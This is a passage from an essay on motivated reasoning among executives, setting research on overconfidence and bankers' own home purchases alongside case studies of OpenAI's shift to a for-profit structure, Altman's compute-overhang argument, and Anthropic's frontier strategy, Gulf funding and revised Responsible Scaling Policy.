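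### Experience and feedback

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, tested whether professionals become less overconfident as results come in. They studied about 230 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the company ranked the managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and sent each of them a table showing the full ranking. The typical bonus was about 22 per cent of basic pay, and managers with better ranks earned more.

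In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers to predict their next ranking and to recall one they had received about two months before. They compared each prediction with a statistical forecast based on the manager's past results. By this measure, 48 per cent of managers were overconfident and 21 per cent were underconfident. The ranking was divided into five equal bands, and managers placed themselves about half a band too high on average. Very experienced managers were just as overconfident as the others.

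Their memories may help explain this. Managers who had done very well remembered their results accurately, while those who had done less well made many mistakes, mostly in their own favour. Poor memory alone does not explain the pattern, because it would also have made some top performers remember their results as worse than they were. The managers with flattering memories were also especially likely to be overconfident about the next quarter.

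Small errors of memory can make a manager overconfident. In an invented example, the five bands are numbered from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a manager's last four results were 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3. If she remembers the 2 as a 3 and one of the 3s as a 4, her remembered average is 3.5, and she is overconfident by half a band. More feedback will not correct her if she misremembers new results in the same way.

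Huffman and colleagues tested whether the managers' predictions could be explained by private information about their own prospects that did not show up in the rankings. They modelled a manager who updates correctly on past results and has whatever private information would best fit the real predictions. The model still did not come close to matching them, and the information it needed was implausible. A model with biased memory fitted better, and the researchers could not reject it statistically.

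This still does not prove that the managers wanted to forget. The company gave them a motive by telling them that a good rank was the key sign of a good manager, but nobody randomly assigned that motive. Some managers may have been slow to learn from any feedback, or may have started out certain that they were good at the job. Confidence may also produce flattering memories, since someone who thinks she is a good manager may fill a gap in her memory with a good result.

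Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so a company that promotes people on their results would have no reason to screen them out. But they hired fewer assistant managers, and in an experiment on management style they gave employees less freedom to make decisions. As a result, they might have fewer people who could correct them.

### Numerical skill

In the best-known study of whether intelligence helps people avoid motivated reasoning, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues reported in 2017 that numerical skill made political bias worse. They showed Americans results from a supposed test of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did not work, since 75 per cent of users improved compared with 84 per cent of the others. People who were good with numbers were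 more likely to notice this, while a reader who looks only at the largest number, the 223 users who got better, would think the cream worked.

Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People with strong numerical skills still did better, but mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, skilled liberals and conservatives disagreed more than unskilled ones did. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, accepting the obvious answer when they like it and working through the figures when they don't. This would be a sophisticated version of Gilovich's two questions, and it would mean that executives, who are often good with numbers, can't rely on that skill to protect them from motivated reasoning.

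Later researchers did not confirm the claim that numerical skill makes the bias larger. Emil Persson and his colleagues did not find this effect in a 2021 preregistered replication, for which they published their plan before collecting the data. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans.

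So there is little reason to think clever people are generally more biased, but these results do not show that they are less biased either. In particular cases, skill may still make it easier to find a justification, whether or not it is correct. For example, someone who understands test chambers can think of more ways a broken fan could produce a misleading result.

### What bankers did with their own money

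Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled large numbers of mortgages together and sold investors a share of the payments, which is called securitisation. Many people later assumed that the bankers knew house prices would collapse and kept selling anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the homes bankers bought for themselves. The bankers' employers gained nothing from these purchases, and the bankers would lose their own money if prices fell.

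The researchers used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to pick 400 midlevel managers who worked on mortgage securities. They compared these managers with 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property and 400 equity analysts, who studied company shares and often worked for similar financial firms. Public records showed when each person had bought and sold homes. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold early, or at least avoided buying more property between 2004 and 2006.

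They did neither. In 2005, the securitisation managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, although the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The managers bought especially eagerly in Southern California, where the boom was larger than in New York. Their buying and selling between 2000 and 2010 left them 2.7 percentage points worse off than the analysts, relative to what each group would have earned by keeping the homes it started with.

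Cheng and colleagues considered why managers who expected a housing crash might still have bought homes. Large bonuses could have tempted them, but the analysts' incomes had risen too, and the managers were not clearly more cautious than the analysts in how much they spent relative to income. The managers could have planned to leave their lenders with the losses, but they did not take out unusually large mortgages or favour states where it was easier to walk away from a loan. The researchers could not see all of the managers' investments, so some managers may have protected themselves in other ways.

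These purchases are strong evidence that most of the managers were not secretly expecting a crash, but they do not show why. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who used all the available information correctly might have missed the bubble. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse on their own homes than managers who bought the securities for investors. This fits the idea that selling something makes people believe in it, but optimists may also be more likely to choose that job.

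A useful comparison would be with people who had similar knowledge but a smaller stake. In a preliminary draft from 2012, the same researchers reported that property lawyers did better on their own homes than the securitisation managers did. This suggests that informed outsiders may have seen risks that the managers missed, but the lawyers could also have done better through luck or because they knew more about individual houses.

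Some bankers did say things they didn't believe. Emails disclosed in lawsuits show people who worked on mortgage securities calling them garbage. But the same people could still have sincerely expected house prices to keep rising, so whether a banker was lying or deceived depends on which belief is in question.

Ward could take a similar test by installing the battery in her own house. Suppose four in five executives who believed in the battery would do so, but only one in five who privately doubted it would. Installing it would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of sincerity. But an executive who had fooled herself would be about as likely to install it as one who had reasoned fairly, so the test would not help distinguish between those two.

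### From managers to chief executives

Chief executives may be further from the facts than the people in these studies. Cheng and colleagues chose midlevel managers partly because they worked closely with the housing market. They mention that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was relatively late to realize, in 2012, that the bank's traders had built up a position that later caused very large losses. A chief executive can hold a convenient, false belief because subordinates gave them a one-sided picture. The chief executive would then be updating honestly, unless they had made bad news unwelcome.

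Executives also get less useful feedback than the store managers did. A manager receives a comparable ranking every quarter, while a chief executive may make only a few very large decisions and wait years for the results. Even then, it may be unclear whether the decision or the economy caused them. If store managers can remain overconfident with such clear feedback, executives probably can too. But executives face lawyers, journalists and shareholders who keep track of their past results, and some could go to prison for misleading investors, a kind of risk that nobody in the E-Settle experiments faced.

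How companies choose their leaders also complicates the comparison. If boards prefer confident candidates, chief executives will be more confident than other managers before they start the job. Researchers who compared the two groups might then wrongly attribute the difference to power or pay.

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives of large US companies in a 2005 paper, which Huffman and colleagues cite as evidence of overconfidence outside the laboratory. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Because an executive's job and reputation already depend on the company, it is usually prudent to cash in options once they are well in profit. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they held their options much longer or kept buying more shares. They found that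 investment at these executives' companies depended more on how much cash the company had available. That makes sense if such leaders think the stock market undervalues their company and are reluctant to raise money by selling new shares.

Like the bankers' homes, the options show what people do when their own money is at risk, but they are a less private test. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes because loyalty can affect whether employees keep their company's shares. Investors may also take a chief executive's sale of shares as a sign that something is wrong, so an executive with private doubts may keep the shares to hide those doubts.

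## OpenAI's leaders and the move from nonprofit to for-profit

Outsiders rarely learn what a company's leaders privately think, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a partial exception. Its co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, kept a journal in 2017 while the founders were deciding whether their nonprofit should become a business. Elon Musk, another co-founder, later sued the company, and his lawyers obtained the journal. Brockman described the entries in court as deeply personal and never meant for the public, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That makes them better evidence of what he believed than his public statements, like the private estimates that researchers paid for in the E-Settle experiments.

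### Why the founders wanted a company

The founders announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Much of the record of what followed comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence, so the company chose what to include. In one from November 2015, Musk already doubted the structure, telling Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

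The argument about money came in 2017. In June the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive lab now needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he wrote that OpenAI should expand from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, as soon as possible. The expansion would cost at most $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a very broad range of activities.

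The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. By 21 July Brockman was proposing that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018.

The founders spent the next two months negotiating over who would own and control the for-profit. Local News Matters reports that one proposal would have given Musk a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11 per cent each. In September Musk registered a public benefit corporation, which the founders called a "b-corp". Such a company can have shareholders and make profits but also has a stated public purpose.

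On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they could not accept his terms, because he might end up with absolute control over AGI. They also admitted that they had "allowed the idea of financial return" to drive their decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's control earlier because they thought their own shares were good enough. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure".

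### What Brockman wrote

Around this time, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Local News Matters dates the entry to August 2017, while *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates it to September. He also wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics".

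By 6 November the talks had collapsed, and Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later, "it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit, only without Musk. He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A few days later he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

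After Musk's lawyers quoted some of these lines in a court filing, OpenAI replied in January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints longer extracts and argues that the missing context changes their meaning. According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever considered accepting Musk's conditions, decided that accepting them and converting later would be deceptive, and never accepted. Musk also knew that they preferred a b-corp. He had talked in September about moving to "B-corp or C-corp or something", in a sentence that his lawyers quoted only in part.

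The context makes Brockman's remark about a lie look better. Right after it, he drafted a true statement to give Musk instead, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He seems to have been avoiding a promise he might break. His prediction about Musk's story is harder to explain, because he used the word "correctly". If he expected to keep quiet about what he still wanted, he expected to palter, or mislead Musk with true statements, though not to lie in the traditional sense. In its reply, OpenAI did not mention the question about $1 billion.

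In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its duty should be to humanity. He gave this reason under a heading that called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". Musk left the board the next month. In March 2019, sixteen months after the November 2017 entry, OpenAI set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns.

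### The trial

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of persuading him to give $38 million to a charity and then turning it into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to reject the claims without a trial, and she refused in January 2026. *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes her order, in which she held that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive. She was deciding whether the claims should go to a jury, and did not find that he had deceived anyone.

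In a deposition before the trial, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). In court in May 2026, he said that he had invested no money in OpenAI and that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. He explained the journal entry by saying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. He maintained that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and pointed out that the nonprofit's own stake was worth as much as $200 billion. He also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary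 of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, but the judge's January order had listed him among those who gave Musk's side assurances about the nonprofit.

On 18 May the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. They also did not rule on what its leaders believed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

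Even a verdict on the merits might have revealed little about the founders' reasoning. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg before the trial that Musk would struggle to show fraud unless someone had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Whether a founder kept such a promise would not show how well he had reasoned, since he could break it for good reasons or keep it while deceiving himself about other matters.

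### A sound reason, a convenient one, or both

The founders' argument about computing costs was convenient for them, since it led to a company in which they could own shares, but it also looks largely correct. Musk gave $38 million and complained, according to Brockman's notes, that he had supplied 70 per cent of the cash. If that share was right, OpenAI had raised around $54 million, about half of one per cent of the $10 billion Sutskever had in mind. Even $10 billion turned out to be too low. Brockman testified that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026).

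Musk reached a similar conclusion about the cost. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He had no shares in OpenAI to protect and later turned some down. But he was not a neutral judge, because he had said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, his car company, and called it the only way to raise so much money.

The order of events also gives some support to the view that the founders honestly changed their minds. Sutskever wrote about computing costs in June and July, weeks before Brockman's question about $1 billion. The founders may already have wanted to be rich, but nothing in the published emails suggests that they invented the computing argument after deciding they wanted shares.

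Still, a company had attractions besides capital. In the November entry, Brockman's first choice was a b-corp with a suitable control structure, his second was a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and his third was quitting to do something else. If he had wanted a company only to pay for computers, a well-funded nonprofit should have been just as good. In the same entry, he put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that more money would not speed up the work at that moment.

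Something else must have made the b-corp preferable. Brockman may have wanted the shares for himself. He may also have doubted that donors would keep giving for long enough. Shares would also have helped with recruitment; Brockman told Musk in January that OpenAI was losing candidates almost entirely over pay. According to Brockman's notes of their conversation, Altman held his own views weakly and cared more about keeping Brockman and Sutskever happy and motivated, so he was willing to work out a b-corp if they would not be happy in the nonprofit. Seven weeks earlier, Altman had emailed Musk that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He may have changed his mind, or the email may have been partly strategic.

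The cost of computers is a reason to sell shares to investors, and competition for staff is a reason to give shares to employees, but neither determines how large a founder's stake should be.

In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever said that money had affected their judgement, described how, and called the attitude wrong, which suggests they were not under a complete illusion of objectivity. However, they wanted the cooperation of the two men they were writing to, so the apology may have been tactical. They could also have recognized their bias about Musk's control but missed it about whether to have a for-profit at all, just as the E-Settle agents recognized only part of their bias.

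The email and the journal give conflicting accounts of how money influenced them. According to the email, the prospect of a financial return had made them too willing to accept Musk's terms, but according to the journal, accepting those terms would have ruined "the economics". An observer who assumes that they wanted to be rich could therefore explain a decision to accept Musk's terms as easily as a decision to reject them.

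The question about $1 billion shows that Brockman had a directional goal, or at least a strong interest in the outcome, but not that the goal changed his mind about anything. Someone who had honestly concluded that AGI required a company would probably also wonder how much he might make from it, so the entry is only weak evidence of motivated reasoning. We can't tell from a diary whether he would have reached the same view of nonprofits with no prospect of owning shares. The two sides in a lawsuit selected the published extracts, which cover only a few months and record the thoughts of one founder. Altman and Sutskever appear mostly as Brockman described them.

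### Altman's argument about spare computing power

The second reversal concerns computing power. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) set out OpenAI's thinking on the dangers of AGI. Altman argued that developing AGI sooner seemed safer, partly because AI developers could coordinate more easily, and partly because it would probably lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A *takeoff* is the period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *compute overhang* is a stock of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use.

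If everyone stopped working on AGI for twenty years and chip prices halved every two and a half years, computing power that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion. Whoever discovered how to build AGI at that point could afford to make it enormously more powerful almost at once. If developers instead reached AGI while it still needed nearly all the chips they could get, they would have to wait for more chips before each further step, which would give other people time to find problems and adapt.

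The argument drew mixed reactions in a thread about Altman's post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. One reader suspected a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman wanted to do anyway, but remembered hearing the point about coordination years earlier from someone who did not run an AI company. A second reader thought Altman was sincere but clearly biased on this question, and was not sure Altman was wrong. A third doubted the logic, arguing that companies could still buy far more chips than they were using in 2023, so AGI might arrive with a large overhang if it came very early.

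In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to deal with climate change later and keeps pumping oil in the meantime. He asked whether such a company's leaders would be lying, or whether their bottom line would bias them even if they were trying to be honest.

A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's production of AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the conflict in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. If a shortage of chips would keep a takeoff slow, making many more of them would remove that protection. Lovely asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

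The $7 trillion plan was only reported, but in January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build data centres. By April 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, a goal it had aimed to reach by 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article defended the chip plan. They argued that an overhang is computing power that nobody is yet using for advanced AI, whereas AI companies put new chips to work immediately, so developers would scale up step by step and could discover safety problems along the way. One defender, who worked on AI chips, added that manufacturers design them for particular kinds of AI system, so a radically different and more dangerous system might not run well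 on them. Critics replied that many of the chips would be flexible enough to run such a system, and that if someone found a much better algorithm, having more chips would allow a larger jump in AI capabilities, even if those chips were already in use.

The critics seem right that the plan conflicts with Altman's original argument, which relied on chips being scarce. The defenders' version is coherent, but it is a different argument, in which the safety of a takeoff depends on how steadily companies use their chips.

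Altman's own later explanations are instead about computing capacity. In a 2025 blog post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them. That October, he told the technology newsletter Stratechery (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*) that it was "brutally difficult" to build enough infrastructure to meet demand, and called the spending a "company scale bet". He also said he would like the chip manufacturer TSMC to build more capacity. In *Our principles* (2026), he attributed OpenAI's "huge amounts of compute" to a belief in universal prosperity.

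*Our principles* also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. It gave the company's early nervousness about releasing its language model GPT-2 as an example of a worry that proved misplaced, but did not mention the compute overhang. Three days later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated that "our strategy has not changed" and that the only responsible way to meet demand was to build more computing power, faster. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman has said that he now expects a faster takeoff than he originally thought and finds this stressful. On his 2023 reasoning, a faster takeoff would be a reason to worry about adding chips.

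In 2023 the overhang argument supported what OpenAI was already doing. Once it began to count against expansion, it disappeared from these explanations, much as Helen Ward remembered that small samples are unreliable only when one went against her. This pattern is more likely if the argument was a convenient justification than if OpenAI's strategy ever depended on it. One reader of the 2023 post had noticed that OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race, which is odd if sooner is safer. But the delay also shows that OpenAI did not always choose the fastest course.

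An honest change of mind could produce the same silence. Altman may have concluded that competitors would buy every available chip whatever OpenAI did, or that more computing power would bring much larger benefits than it seemed to in 2023 because AI had become useful. Executives also choose reasons to suit their audience, and a post about the risks of AGI calls for different reasons than an interview about data centres. The 2023 argument may have been partly strategic, aimed at readers who were worried about OpenAI's speed. The only evidence here is public statements, with no private record like Brockman's journal to compare them with.

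## Anthropic's leaders and the argument for building at the frontier

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They were led by Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mention personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable AI models. When it went public in November 2026, it warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but that has since fallen towards $1 trillion.

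The leaders' case for building something they consider so dangerous has four premises: someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does; a company that cares about safety can improve how the industry builds it; the company must be among the leaders to have that influence; and its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. Anyone who accepts all four can conclude that the responsible course is also the one that made the founders' shares valuable, which is convenient for the founders but may also be correct.

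### How much room each premise leaves

Helen Ward could tell herself that if she did not sell her battery, a competitor would sell one just as risky. The claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. Several well-funded companies are trying to build it, which leaves little room for wishful thinking about whether anyone will succeed, but more about how soon. The claim would look weaker if one company slowed down and others followed, or if a government made them all slow down. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But each company's continued work is part of the other's evidence for this. If all the companies keep going because they expect the rest to, then the claim that someone will build powerful AI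 anyway is true partly because they believe it.

The claim that a careful company can improve the industry is the easiest to check. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for when to hold back. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have now done so, and say that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies. Rivals could have copied the form of the policy without its substance, or thought of it themselves. But CA23 (2026), a severe critic of the company's strategy, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

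This premise also requires Anthropic to be more careful than whoever would lead in its place, and wishful thinking can more easily affect that judgment. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about September 2026, worries that the company has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would make its own acceleration harder to justify on safety grounds. In March 2026 someone leaked a memo in which Amodei described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei apologized for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". His distrust may well be fair, though. He had worked with Altman for years, and he and his colleagues distrusted OpenAI's leaders before they had a company of their own to defend.

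"Among the leaders" could mean slightly behind, level with or ahead of rivals. Anthropic's record suggests that it did not need to be ahead, since rivals copied its RSP even though its best public model was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 when it published the policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and does not compete to build them, had helped to develop and promote the idea. Perhaps the rivals would have ignored METR if no competitor had gone first, so the episode is decent evidence that a company needs to be close to the front, but poor evidence that it needs to lead. Influence over governments may work differently, and CA23 counts commercial success as extremely useful for that.

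The claim that Anthropic has not sped up the race too much leaves the most room for wishful judgement, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh thinks the acceleration has been significant. He argues that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, that Chinese developers advanced by training their models on its models' output, and that competition from Anthropic led OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. But rivals also put pressure on one another, so even if spending jumped after an Anthropic release, nobody could tell how much of the pressure came from Anthropic. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement of its views, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the statement never discussed anyone's incentives. He thought that the founders, funders and staff would all have strong incentives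 to accelerate, and that a promise to resist those incentives needed a long justification.

Because the argument needs all four premises, small biases can add up. Suppose that an observer with nothing at stake gives the first premise an 80 per cent chance, and gives each of the others 80 per cent if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Someone who wants the argument to succeed might raise each figure by 4.5 points, about half the gap that Thaler found between welcome and unwelcome political messages, and get 0.845⁴, or 51 per cent. The argument would then seem probably right instead of probably wrong, though no single judgement looks unreasonable. A critic who wanted the argument to fail could just as easily lower each figure by 4.5 points and get 0.755⁴, or 32 per cent.

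### Releasing models at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave safety research as a major reason for the company to exist. It argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also admitted that this kind of research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. The company began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

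Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who had spoken with Amodei in 2022, both took this caution as a promise that Anthropic would not push the public frontier forward. Some employees later replied that this had been a general inclination at the time and never an explicit commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as more capable than its rivals' models, and it went on to release more models at the frontier.

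By then Anthropic needed customers and investors to pay for larger training runs, and a second-best model attracts fewer of both. There was also new evidence that the situation had changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success had set off the public race that Anthropic's restraint might have helped to delay. Someone with no shares in the company could reasonably have concluded that holding back now achieved less. That conclusion supports catching up with competitors, but moving ahead of them needs further justification.

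In a public reply to a critic in October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone (reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He added that this works far better from the frontier, which he called "one lesson I've learned repeatedly".

Zarkesh remembers Anthropic's position changing more. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

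The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's leaders may always have aimed to influence the industry by example, but come to think that this required being at the front rather than near it. Amodei's phrase about a lesson learned implies that his view of this changed, and if so, it changed in the direction that suited the business. The lesson would be strong evidence if Anthropic had proposed similar safety measures both when it was behind and when it was at the front, and rivals had adopted them only when it was at the front. The spread of the RSP in 2023 and 2024 does not fit that pattern well.

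### Money from the Gulf

In a 2024 essay, Amodei had argued that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them. Anthropic had also declined Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

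In the message, which *WIRED* obtained, he conceded that the investment would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his remark that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for running a business. He wrote that he wished the company were not in this position, but that it needed the capital to stay competitive.

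Amodei's opinion of the Gulf governments seems not to have changed at all, which fits poorly with the idea that motivated reasoners persuade themselves a problem doesn't exist. Someone who had fooled himself about these governments would more likely have concluded that they were reforming, or that investors have no influence. However, the message is weaker evidence of Amodei's views than Brockman's journal is of Brockman's, because Amodei needed his colleagues to accept the decision and must have known that some of them would dislike it.

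The decision also depended on how badly Anthropic needed this particular money and whether it could take the money and stay independent, and a wish could have affected Amodei's reasoning about both. He wrote that the prospect of further investment could give the Gulf states some soft power over the company. He proposed to find out how much they would invest without conditions, and to hold firm if they asked for any. That plan relied on a forecast of how he would act under pressure. The auditor in Moore and Tetlock's four-year story would have made the same forecast in his first year, probably sincerely.

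The main change in 2025 was that staying at the frontier cost more. This was a reason to look for more money, but equally a reason to ask whether the company still needed to be there. Anthropic's leaders had already accepted the argument that it did, so the need for Gulf money followed almost automatically. If that argument even slightly overstated the need to be at the frontier, the error carried over into the decision about Gulf money.

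### Changing the Responsible Scaling Policy

The first RSP defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need stronger defences against misuse and theft. According to PC Gamer, the policy stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to protect them. Williams and Freund quote a later version, which called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

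Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace it from a footnote in the first version, which covered an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any case where a developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the third version dropped the commitment to pause. It also turned the more demanding future protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would try to promote but did not promise to follow alone.

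The commitment had become more likely to constrain Anthropic. Its leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within about two years, and the old policy seemed to require security strong enough to stop the most capable government hackers. Nobody knew how to provide that quickly, so keeping the rule could have meant a long pause while competitors carried on.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The US government had moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it. And one company could not put some of the protections at the higher levels in place alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited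 "heightened competition", and an executive told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some of this was new evidence. In 2023 Anthropic had openly said that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached them. They were not, and an honest person would take that into account. The company also learned that the tests were ambiguous. But competition was not new evidence, since the exception for reckless rivals shows that, when the company wrote the first version, it had already considered competitors who might not hold back.

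Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, however, saw it mainly as the repair of a badly designed rule. One fault was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find its own models dangerous, because such a finding could force it to stop. Karnofsky did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements, but he had felt that pressure.

This is a worry about motivated reasoning inside the company, and it is a reason both for and against the change. Companies write rules in advance because they expect to reason less fairly when they have to decide. A strict rule, though, gives the staff who assess the danger a strong reason to want a particular answer. Removing the penalty makes it easier for them to report honestly that a model is dangerous, but it also means that such a report need not stop anything. The revised policy relies on public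 reporting instead. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise that the company would break or explain away. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections, but fault it for leaving outsiders dependent on its own reports. They also argue that if, as Anthropic says, no company can be safe alone, it should press harder for strong regulation than it has. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think the company simply broke its commitments.

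The history of the exception looks like the gradual slide that Moore and Tetlock describe, but a series of honest corrections would look much the same. Unlike their auditor, Anthropic published every version, so anyone could compare them.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

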